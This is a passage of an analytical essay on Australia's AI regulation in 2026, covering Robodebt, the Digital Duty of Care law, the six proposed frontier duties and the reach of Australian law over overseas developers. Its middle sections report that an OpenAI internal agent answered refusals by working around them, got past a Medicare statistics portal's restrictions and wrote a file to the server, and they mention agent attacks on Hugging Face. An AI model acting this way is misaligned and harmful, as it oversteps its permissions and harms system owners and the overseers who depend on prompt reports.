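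Supporters of existing law can also cite Robodebt, because the scheme was already illegal. The royal commission blamed serious failings in the public service and in the institutions that should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. A new statute would not have given officials the courage to object. But people could hardly enforce existing law against a calculation they could not see, and the disclosure duties would have addressed that.

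Suppose an agency built a new Robodebt that used a frontier model to read people's payslips and write the debt letters. The model's developer would have duties under a frontier law, and an outside evaluator might find that the model misread some payslips. But the evaluator would have no reason to examine the agency's instruction to average people's income, which only a duty on the agency would cover.

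UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* noted that the government had accepted both recommendations on automation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* consultation drew more than 40 submissions on the legal framework. Yet in April 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney wrote in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that nothing had changed. She said the government was introducing automated decisions in aged care and the National Disability Insurance Scheme, with little room for people to override them. An article in The New Daily (2026) added that a reviewer, even at the Administrative Review Tribunal, could only order another assessment, after which the system would decide again, which is hard to reconcile with a clear path to review.

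### The July 2026 priorities

On 20 July 2026, five days after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI, six ministers issued a joint statement on AI safety. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* has five items, each with a minister in charge:

- a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design their services to prevent harm (Anika Wells, communications);
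- consultation on a second round of privacy reform (Michelle Rowland, attorney-general);
- AI safety at work, through an existing forum of government, employers and unions (Amanda Rishworth, employment);
- options for consumer law to deal with "surveillance pricing", in which a shop uses data about customers to set prices, and with AI agents that buy things for people (Andrew Leigh, competition);
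- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies (Rowland again).

Frontier models appeared only as background, in a paragraph about the AI Safety Institute's tests and research. In *Communications consumer peak body welcomes AI guardrails to harness benefits, manage risk* (2026), the consumer body ACCAN called the announcement significant but hoped for "real enforcement".

Henry Fraser was more critical, writing that most of the items were old policies that ministers had neglected for months or years and that fitted awkwardly under the label of AI safety. The government had promised the duty of care and consultation on privacy in 2024, and the royal commission had recommended rules for automated decisions in 2023. In October 2025 Treasury had found consumer law basically fit to deal with AI, yet nine months later AI's risks to consumers had become a priority. Fraser's larger complaint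 was that nobody had explained how the items fitted together or who would coordinate them. The prime minister's new Office of AI might have done so, but its powers and budget were unclear.

A list of reforms can be useful without being a coherent programme. Fake nudes and surveillance pricing, for example, are different problems that different ministers can reasonably handle. But incoherence causes trouble when one system falls under several laws. If an employer used a chatbot to question staff about their health, the regulators for employment, privacy and online safety might each be responsible for part of the case. Bello y Villarino and Fraser counted at least 21 state and federal policies on government use of AI alone. In *Australian AI regulation*, the law firm Lander & Rogers told its business clients that coherence was the key issue.

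Fraser had called the duty of care a possible "bright spot", and ministers moved quickly on it. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026. It sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported that companies must assess their risks every year. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, Chaney added an amendment to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. Children may still use chatbots.

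The Greens' conditions for supporting the bill included a right for people to sue. In *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the government's original plan aimed to prevent harm and offered no such route to compensation. Popa described the right as applying to social media companies, while Information Age reported that it also applied to AI, so a court may need to decide whether it covers chatbots.

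The legislation is a substantial win for those who want the law to deal with present harms, and it will bind frontier developers that offer chatbots to the public. But it covers online services, so it would not have stopped Robodebt. It is also not designed for a model that escapes during training, before the public can use it.

### Whether Parliament can do both

People who worry about catastrophe usually reply that Parliament can pass both kinds of law. Charlton's July speech already gave each kind of risk its own tier, as Maddocks noted. The government announced the six frontier duties only 15 days before the duty of care passed, although announcing duties takes much less work than legislating them.

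The remedies for present harms and frontier risks also overlap. The Robodebt royal commission wanted open rules and an independent auditor because the agency running the program could not be trusted to check itself. Campaigners want published safety frameworks and outside evaluation of frontier models for the same reason. An evaluator with access to a model can test both whether it encourages self-harm and whether it helps with a cyberattack. The overlap is smaller for discrimination, because an employer's data and instructions can make a fair model produce unfair results.

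Incident reports could also serve both groups if the law defines incidents broadly. The duty announced in November is to tell the government about cybersecurity incidents, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). Under that wording, a company would have to report a hack of its systems, but perhaps not a chatbot that had encouraged hundreds of teenagers to stop eating.

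Bello y Villarino and Fraser's argument about timing is harder to accept. They cite the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that regulation is easy to change before anyone can foresee the need, and expensive to change once the need is obvious. Robodebt did great damage, but a court could stop it and a later government could change the rules. Neither would be possible after extinction, which is a reason not to delay frontier duties until every present harm has its own statute.

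Parliament's time is limited, however. The duty of care took about two years from promise to passage, and Labor needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. A frontier law that took as long would pass in late 2028, after the next election. The opposition has promised to repeal the duty of care if it wins, so the government may also have to spend time defending the law it has just passed. Rules for automated decisions, which the royal commission recommended in 2023, could easily be delayed further.

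The two causes also need some of the same staff. Weatherall reports that the head of the AI Safety Institute plans to work on both immediate harms and frontier risks, with about A$7.4 million a year. If each employee cost A$200,000, that would pay for 37 people and leave nothing for computing power. Specialists assigned to test companion chatbots would be unavailable to test whether models can evade human control.

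The word "safety" can hide these choices. Ministers used it in July for privacy and shop prices, and in November for the security of frontier models. A regulator with a broad safety mandate would receive thousands of complaints about scams and none about a loss of control over AI that had not yet happened, so it would face constant pressure to move staff to scams. If the regulator's mandate were narrow, ministers could say they had dealt with AI safety while a disabled person still had no one who could overrule a computer's decision. Legislators could reduce both risks by listing the harms each regulator must cover and requiring it to report how many staff work on each harm.

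## The Medicare portal breach and the six duties proposed in 2026

On 15 July 2026, seven months after his ministers dropped the mandatory guardrails, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told an audience at the University of Sydney that he would legislate national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described this as a significant change of policy, but the announcement had little to do with frontier models. In the accompanying media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised that large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply, cut their consumption when the grid was under strain and use water efficiently. They also promised that companies would not train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

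The release mentions safety only briefly, mostly where it promises the consumer priorities that followed five days later. It includes no duty to test a model or report an incident. In the speech, Albanese based his argument on sovereignty and warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He did not know that an American company's AI agent had broken into an Australian government website nearly four weeks earlier.

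### What the agent did

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. The portal that the agent entered, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, is separate from the systems that hold patients' records. Researchers use it to look up totals, such as how often doctors billed Medicare for a particular test.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then got past the Medicare portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public files. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June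 in the United States, so published accounts give both dates.

OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. A spokesperson gave a vaguer public account in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026), saying that the information "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names" and not mentioning the test file. That file did no known damage, but by creating it the agent changed something on a government server as well as reading from it.

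Ministers agreed that the harm was small. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data consisted of totals that the government had since published. The public cannot check this, because the detailed account comes from OpenAI and the government has kept its own findings secret. But nobody has produced contrary evidence, and a statistics portal is unlikely to hold patient files.

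The agent's activity on other websites is less clear. In September Albanese named three websites that OpenAI's models might have interacted with, run by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles said that these interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to the later account, the agent tried to get non-public data from the institute. If that attempt failed, the interactions could still have involved only public information, but an attempt at unauthorised access is hardly normal use of a website.

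The breach is weak evidence for the extinction warnings, because the agent had an ordinary task and nothing suggests that it sought power or tried to resist its developers. The breach is much better evidence that a model can respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it, and that its developer can fail to notice for weeks.

### Three months to reach the prime minister

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in response to a request from Senator Fatima Payman. These documents and the September announcement show the following sequence of events.

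| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's cybersecurity team starts to deal with the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency informs the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
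| 19 September | News reaches the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese discloses the breach in New York | 97 |

For at least part of the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and several other services. The company then reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the Australian activity. Without the more conspicuous attacks in July, the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered for much longer.

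The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had documented the breach but did not tell the Australian government. It then emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day, where members of the public report possible security flaws. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, cites a Guardian report that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. The company offered a briefing and described the matter as a "security vulnerability", so Services Australia's staff treated the email as a tip about a flaw and spent the following Monday checking whether the flaw was real. The email might have reached a minister sooner if it had opened by saying that OpenAI's own system had broken in.

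The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay before the news reached Albanese's office. The documents also show political staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Albanese blamed the company, saying it had taken "way too long", and complained directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September for the breach and its handling of it.

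The portal was an old system, and Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected platform for open data. In October, several government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a common programming language. A law on AI developers would not repair weak government websites, which would remain exposed to criminals and to AI agents run by companies the law does not cover.

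### The joint committee

Parliament appointed the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, before anyone in government knew about the breach. Its members came from both major parties, and Senator Jonno Duniam of the opposition Liberal Party co-chaired it. By the time it questioned the AI companies in early October, the breach was its most pressing subject.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's chief executive gave evidence in person. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who appeared alongside Anthropic and apologised. Altman had already answered to Albanese in a private conversation, so members of parliament had no chance to question him about the 29 days.

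The monitoring of training runs that Kwon described to the committee addresses a weakness, but its value depends on how quickly it raises an alarm. In June the agent needed about an hour, so an alert that a person read the next morning would have come too late to stop it, though it would have shortened the 54 days. The new monitoring is also voluntary, so OpenAI could weaken it later without breaking any Australian law.

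On 12 October the committee sent Albanese the letter recommending that independent experts be placed inside AI companies. Xinhua reports that its members also wanted an immediate review of the protections on all government data repositories. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the government was accused of vetting the text and that one senator was worried about interference. If officials did see the letter first, it is weaker evidence of what the committee would have said on its own.

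The committee's final report in November also supported an AI safety regulator, as Dynamic Business reported, but acknowledged that Albanese had already announced one. He had made the main decision on regulation two weeks before the committee he was supposed to hear from finished its work.

### The rapid review

Albanese had also commissioned a "rapid review" within the government. According to Bot Mutiny, his department ran it, with help from Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and the national cyber security coordinator. These bodies had the technical knowledge and the documents, but Services Australia was helping to review its own handling of OpenAI's email.

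On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles said the unpublished report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". That may be true of the government as a whole, but it is an odd description of an old portal that an AI agent broke into while researching medical spending. Outsiders cannot see what the reviewers based it on.

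Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Misaligned behaviour means conduct that goes against what a system's developers or users intended. Such a rule would therefore cover more than hacking, and a company would have to report an agent that deceived the company's engineers even if the agent never left its servers. However, the government has agreed only to consider a rule. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the review sets no reporting rule and no start date.

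Recommendation 4 is meant to get companies to report incidents promptly, including "near misses". It suggests protecting AI developers and others who disclose incidents, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules for cyberattacks. Under those rules, a company that tells the Australian Signals Directorate about an attack can generally expect the government not to use the disclosure in regulatory action against it. A regulator can still investigate using evidence from elsewhere.

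The reasoning is that companies hide mistakes when reporting them leads to a fine. Protection makes most sense for near misses, such as the failed attempt on the health institute's data, which a government would otherwise never hear about. It makes less sense for incidents that a company must report anyway. If OpenAI could have avoided any penalty by sending its September email, it would have had little reason to prevent the breach.

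Recommendation 8 is for the Attorney-General's Department to explore changes to criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the new regulations. Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

Existing criminal law is hard to apply to an autonomous agent. Hacking offences generally require a person who meant to access a computer system and knew they had no permission. An agent is not a legal person, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant to enter the portal. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, drew an analogy with a gun, saying that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

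A failure-to-prevent offence avoids the problem because the fault lies in the company's precautions rather than anyone's intentions. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The wording of the AI proposal leaves open who would have to prove what. Most of the evidence is on the company's servers, so it will be much easier for the company to describe its precautions than for prosecutors to prove they were unreasonable.

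If the offence had existed in June, a prosecutor could easily have shown that OpenAI developed the model. Showing "harmful conduct" would have been harder because Prime Minister Albanese called the consequences minor. On whether OpenAI took reasonable steps, the prosecutor could have asked why it added monitoring only after the breach. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws. Several Australian AI experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted under existing law, but the company will not face criminal penalties. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to the Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), published in The New Indian Express.

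### The six duties

On the day it released the recommendations, the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies and a new AI safety regulator to enforce them. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the duties are separate from the review's proposals. They would form part of the same AI standards legislation as the rules on data centres and copyright. Each duty is so far only about one sentence long, so its effect will depend on the details the government adds.

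Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment. This is the duty most likely to have prevented the breach, because it would apply during training and internal use, before any customer has the model. But in the AI industry, "security" can mean either preventing theft of a model or preventing the model from harming others. Preventing theft of OpenAI's models would not have protected Services Australia. The duty would have helped only if it had required someone to enforce limits on what an agent without the usual safeguards could reach on the internet.

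Companies would also have to identify and manage the serious risks of their models. OpenAI could have complied in June and still missed the problem, since a question about medical spending does not sound dangerous. To catch it, the company would have had to assess what the agent could do with its tools, whatever its task. The government has not defined "serious" either. If the word covers only mass casualties or severe economic damage, an agent that breaks into a minor government website would not qualify, although the same behaviour on a hospital's network could kill people.

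The duty to notify the government rapidly of incidents has the most predictable effect. Australian businesses that pay a ransom to hackers must already report the payment within 72 hours. If the same limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. Legislators could address that delay by also requiring companies to log their agents' actions and review the logs regularly. They could also name the office that receives reports and specify what a report must contain, which would have saved most of the nine days that the government lost.

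It is still unclear which incidents companies would have to report. The Associated Press gives "misaligned behavior" as an example, while So lists cybersecurity incidents. So's narrower version would have covered the Medicare portal breach, but only the Associated Press's broader one would clearly cover an agent that tried to break in and failed.

The fourth duty is to allow independent evaluation of models, which does not require anyone to test a model before release. A company could release an untested model and still comply with this duty if no evaluator had asked for access. The duty to identify serious risks might require the company to do some testing itself, depending on the final wording. On this point the plan is weaker than the guardrails the government dropped, one of which expressly required developers to test a model before putting it on the market.

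Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The duty would give the institute a right to the access it now negotiates for, but not the staff to use it. The duty would have made little difference in June, because the institute had been open for about two weeks and the agent was an unreleased prototype, which evaluators with access only to finished models would not have seen. An evaluator testing earlier versions inside OpenAI might have noticed that they tended to work around refusals, but would also have needed some power to make the company act.

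Companies would have to publish and maintain safety and security frameworks. OpenAI has published one voluntarily since 2023, so this duty would have changed nothing in June unless the law had also penalised departures from the framework or prescribed what it must say about agents in training. The duty would have more effect on a less transparent developer, or on one that decided to stop publishing.

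Finally, companies would have to comply with new standards and rules as the technology changes. This duty could not have prevented the breach, but it could prevent a similar one. A regulator that learned how the agent had behaved could use that knowledge to make a rule for all frontier developers within months, without waiting for Parliament to pass another law. The risk is that ministers leave all the difficult questions to these later rules and pass a statute with little in it. The government has not said who would write the standards or whether Parliament could reject them.

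### What the government has not decided

Albanese said the standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, but neither "frontier" nor "operate" has a legal definition yet. Almost any definition would cover OpenAI, since it sells ChatGPT to Australians. A laboratory with no Australian customers might not be covered, even though one of its agents could reach an Australian server just as easily. The law would also have to cover unreleased models to include the kind of system that caused the breach.

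The government has promised "significant penalties" without giving amounts. It has described a regulator that can punish companies, but has not said whether that regulator could also order a company to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. A fine is probably enough for a late incident report, but if a model gives people dangerous capabilities, a fine after release would come too late, particularly if the company had published the parameters. If the bill contains no power to stop a release, the company will make the final decision even when the AI Safety Institute has found a serious danger.

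The government also has not published an estimate of what the duties would cost. It says it will do more work and consultation before giving further details. Companies will therefore have several months to argue over definitions, and those definitions could matter more than anything ministers announced in November.

### Security instead of extinction

When ministers justified the plan in their published remarks on 15 July and 10 November, the threat they described was a breach of security by a foreign company that had been slow to admit it. They did not mention human extinction. Albanese spoke in November of "generational opportunities" and of social licence, meaning the public's willingness to accept an industry. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) quotes him as saying the task was to "shape AI rather than AI shape us". The Straits Times reported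 that Marles called for "greater risk management of AI capabilities" and said AI was "not a technology that we can run away from".

The campaigners who began with the extinction warnings have therefore got much of what they asked for without persuading ministers to repeat those warnings in public. Albanese had decided to legislate on AI before he heard about the breach, but his plan then was mostly about electricity, water and copyright. The main duties on frontier models appeared after it. This change between July and November suggests that the breach, as an actual incident, did more to bring about those duties than any estimate of the chance of disaster.

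A bill designed around the June breach will probably be strong on reporting and containment, because those failed. It may be weaker on biological weapons or on models that behave well only during testing, because neither has yet embarrassed an Australian government. A minister who has promised to prevent another Medicare breach can also claim success while those dangers remain.

### Reactions

OpenAI said that it would work with the government on the legislation and was studying the review's recommendations. Its support is useful, but it has conceded little so far. Kwon had already accepted mandatory incident reporting, which any company that had just apologised for a late report would find hard to oppose. OpenAI's response to a duty to test models before release, or to a power to block a release, would be better evidence of how much regulation it will accept.

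Toby Walsh, the UNSW professor of AI, thought fines would not work. "These companies are incredibly wealthy," he said, in remarks Bot Mutiny quoted from the Guardian, "and it's almost impossible to fine them enough." He wanted the people in charge to face criminal liability. A fixed penalty of A$50 million supports his point, since it would be less than 0.2% of the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. But Parliament can tie a fine to a company's size, as it did two weeks later in the Digital Duty of Care legislation. The failure-to-prevent offence would not satisfy Walsh either, because the review describes it as an offence by the company, not its executives.

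Two computer scientists at Monash University in Melbourne welcomed the plan but wanted it to go further. The university released their comments, which appear in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). Chetan Arora, who works on the engineering of AI agents, called the plan "a genuinely good first step" but said reporting was only half the job. He thought the breach began as a failure of permissions, because the agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when a system refused it access. He proposed that companies write down what each deployed agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. Before deploying a particularly powerful agent, a company would also have to justify giving it autonomy, much as engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case before starting up a plant.

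Arora's proposal addresses the cause of the breach more directly than most of the six duties, but it would have needed two changes to work in June. First, he applied it to deployed agents, and the agent in the breach was still inside OpenAI, so the rule would have to cover training as well. Second, a written boundary does not stop an agent that ignores refusals, so the company would have to enforce it from outside the model, for example by blocking the agent's access to any website it had no permission to use.

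His colleague Geoff Webb wanted the law to make creators and deployers responsible for what their systems do, with no "grey zones" in which nobody is accountable. Liability would give companies a reason to take care even where the regulator had no specific rule. It works best when the damage is large enough to justify a lawsuit but small enough for the company to pay. The Medicare breach caused little measurable loss, so OpenAI would have owed little, and a catastrophe could bankrupt the company long before it had compensated everyone. Liability is therefore a good supplement to the six duties but cannot replace them.

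Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the people who would test models and investigate incidents: "Where are those people in the plan?" A regulator that cannot understand a company's test results will have to rely on the company's explanation of them.

The plan also does little for the public's right to know, which is the main concern it raises for civil liberties. Companies would have to report incidents to the government, but not to the public. Australian privacy law already requires many organisations to notify people when a leak of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm, but it would not have applied to a breach that exposed only totals and program files. Australians learned about this breach because Albanese chose to announce it, and about the government's delays because a senator asked for the documents. If recommendation 4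 leads to broad protection for what companies disclose, officials may have another reason to keep incident reports confidential. Parliament could require the regulator to publish a summary of each serious incident once the affected systems were secure.

The unions wanted the protections in place before companies could train frontier models in Australia. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain and attracted the computing power used for training. She called copyright licensing the main barrier to this, which put her at odds with the government's promise to artists in July.

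She argues that a company with billions of dollars' worth of equipment near Sydney has more to lose from an Australian regulator than one that only sells subscriptions in Australia. But the government would also have more to lose if that company left, so it might enforce the law less strictly if the company threatened to go.

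## Whether Australia can bind overseas developers

Australia can pass a law that applies to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but most of what it would need to enforce that law is overseas, including the companies' executives, most of their money, and the logs of what their models did. Sceptics say developers would ignore a national law, or keep their best models away from a market with less than 2% of the world's economic output. Supporters reply that these companies want Australian customers, government contracts and data centre sites, and that the government can attach conditions to all three.

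The dispute depends partly on what developers must already do elsewhere. An Australian duty that repeats a foreign one adds little burden, so developers have little reason to resist it, but Australians also gain little from it.

### What foreign rules already require

The European Union has the most demanding rules. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from cyberattack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted by Mishcon de Reya). These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover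 or €15 million, whichever is larger, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A code of practice supplies the detail that the Act lacks. Under the code, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They should also bring in outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it, and it must show compliance in some other way.

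The Commission's AI Office began enforcement by sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute has the budget for about as many.

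California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

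The United States has no equivalent federal statute. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Donald Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

| Rules | Who is covered | Testing | Publication | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
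|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's six duties (proposed) | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia; neither term defined | Identify serious risks; allow independent evaluation | Safety and security framework | "Rapid"; no period set | "Significant"; no amount set |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer must test; Commission can run its own evaluation | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where needed | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
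| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above US$500 million revenue | Assess catastrophic risks; no compulsory outside test | Safety framework; report on each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | US$1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |
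| White House accord | Companies that signed | Outside auditors | No legal duty | No legal deadline | None |

The developer of the model described in the first section, which was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have extra duties in Europe but none in California. American penalties are also small for companies the size of OpenAI, which spent US$1 million on research and development about every half hour in 2025.

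### What an Australian law would add

Much of the Australian plan would duplicate these rules. A large developer that sells in Europe and California already assesses its models for serious risks, secures them and publishes a framework. The Australian regulator could accept the same documents, which would save companies money and free its staff to check whether the documents are accurate.

Australia would mainly gain prompt news of incidents that affect Australians. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a large increase in the risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare breach almost certainly fell outside it. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to Brussels. Even the EU has had trouble getting such news. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the new European powers, describes a complaint by Brando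 Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, so the case shows only that a reporting duty is weak when nobody can enforce it.

An Australian law would also give Australian evaluators a legal right of access to models. California gives them no such right, and the European Commission has no obligation to share its access or findings with Australia. The right would add little if the Australian institute only repeated European tests. It would be more useful if Australian and European evaluators divided the work, for instance with Australians testing how agents behave on Australian government systems.

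A domestic law would also protect Australians against changes in American policy. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. Companies can leave the White House accord without penalty. If California's statute were struck down or overridden, the Australian duty to publish a framework would no longer duplicate it.

### Fines and a local representative

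A company does not need an office in Australia to come under Australian law. In 2016 the Federal Court fined Valve, an American video game company with no Australian office, A$3 million for misleading Australian customers about refunds. The court rejected Valve's argument that it did not carry on business in Australia. A frontier AI law could apply the same test to any developer with Australian customers.

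Collecting fines is harder. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, but they generally refuse to enforce a foreign government's fines, and California's statute on foreign judgments explicitly excludes them. If OpenAI refused to pay, the Australian government would have to pursue assets in Australia, such as the local subsidiary's bank account or payments that Australian customers owed OpenAI. A subsidiary that only does marketing may own little. It is also a separate company, so Parliament would have to make it responsible for its parent's conduct.

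The EU avoids part of this problem by requiring developers based elsewhere to appoint an authorised representative in the EU (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The regulator can then write to the representative, who must produce documents. The Australian Parliament could go further and require developers to leave a bond in Australia, from which the regulator could take unpaid fines.

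A small market also limits how large a fine can usefully be. Suppose a developer earns US$50 billion a year worldwide, with 2% of it from Australia. If leaving Australia would cost it profit equal to 30% of its sales there, it would lose US$300 million a year. It would therefore stay if Australian duties added US$10 million a year to what it already spends on meeting other governments' requirements. But a fine of 5% of global revenue, the maximum in the new Digital Duty of Care legislation, would be US$2.5 billion. A developer that expected to pay such a fine more than about once in eight years would do better to leave.

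If the same developer earns 20% of its revenue in Europe, leaving would cost it US$3 billion a year, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be US$1.5 billion. The EU could therefore impose its maximum fine every year and the developer would still be better off staying. The revenue figures are assumptions, but the difference between Australia and Europe comes mainly from the size of their markets. Australia has enough leverage to make companies report incidents and hand over documents, but much less to impose requirements that would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

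### Contracts, data centres and blocking orders

The government does not need a new law to refuse to buy from a company. In February 2025 it banned products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal government devices. It could also write conditions into contracts, such as a duty to keep an agent's logs and report incidents within a day, and sue a company that broke them. Both measures work only on developers who want government business. If a banned model was the best one for finding flaws in government software, the ban would make the old systems that worried Katy Gallagher harder to repair.

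Ministers have discussed data centres more than any other source of leverage. BowerGroupAsia's *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards*, an update for business clients, reports that the government wants to use data centre approvals to get companies to meet its expectations. The government believes it can bargain because Australia has skilled workers, energy, stable government and a place in the Five Eyes intelligence network. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* lists safety, energy and water among the requirements that the new standards would cover, but this could mean the safety of the site rather than of models.

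An approval normally binds whoever runs the site, often a local operator that rents computing capacity to the developer. The government would have to require that operator to accept only tenants that complied with the frontier duties. It would also need the power to suspend an approval, because a condition that applies only before construction gives the government no leverage over the company afterwards. The states also have a say, and Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future* notes that Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed key parts of the data-centre plan in July. Refusing a site would not affect a developer with no plans to build in Australia.

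A blocking order would cut a company off from its Australian customers. Courts already order internet providers to block websites that distribute pirated films, and Parliament could create a similar power to block AI services. Many people would get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Ordering the large cloud companies to stop reselling the model from Australian data centres would probably be more effective, because businesses rely on those services and would not want to break the law. But the order would also cut off hospitals, banks and software companies that had built products on the model, so ministers would hesitate to use it when a developer had only filed a report late.

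A more serious weakness is that blocking restricts only what Australians can use and does nothing about dangers from abroad. Blocking Australians' access to ChatGPT in June would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal. If the regulator stopped the sale of a model that could help someone design a pathogen, a criminal in another country could still use it.

### Open-weight models

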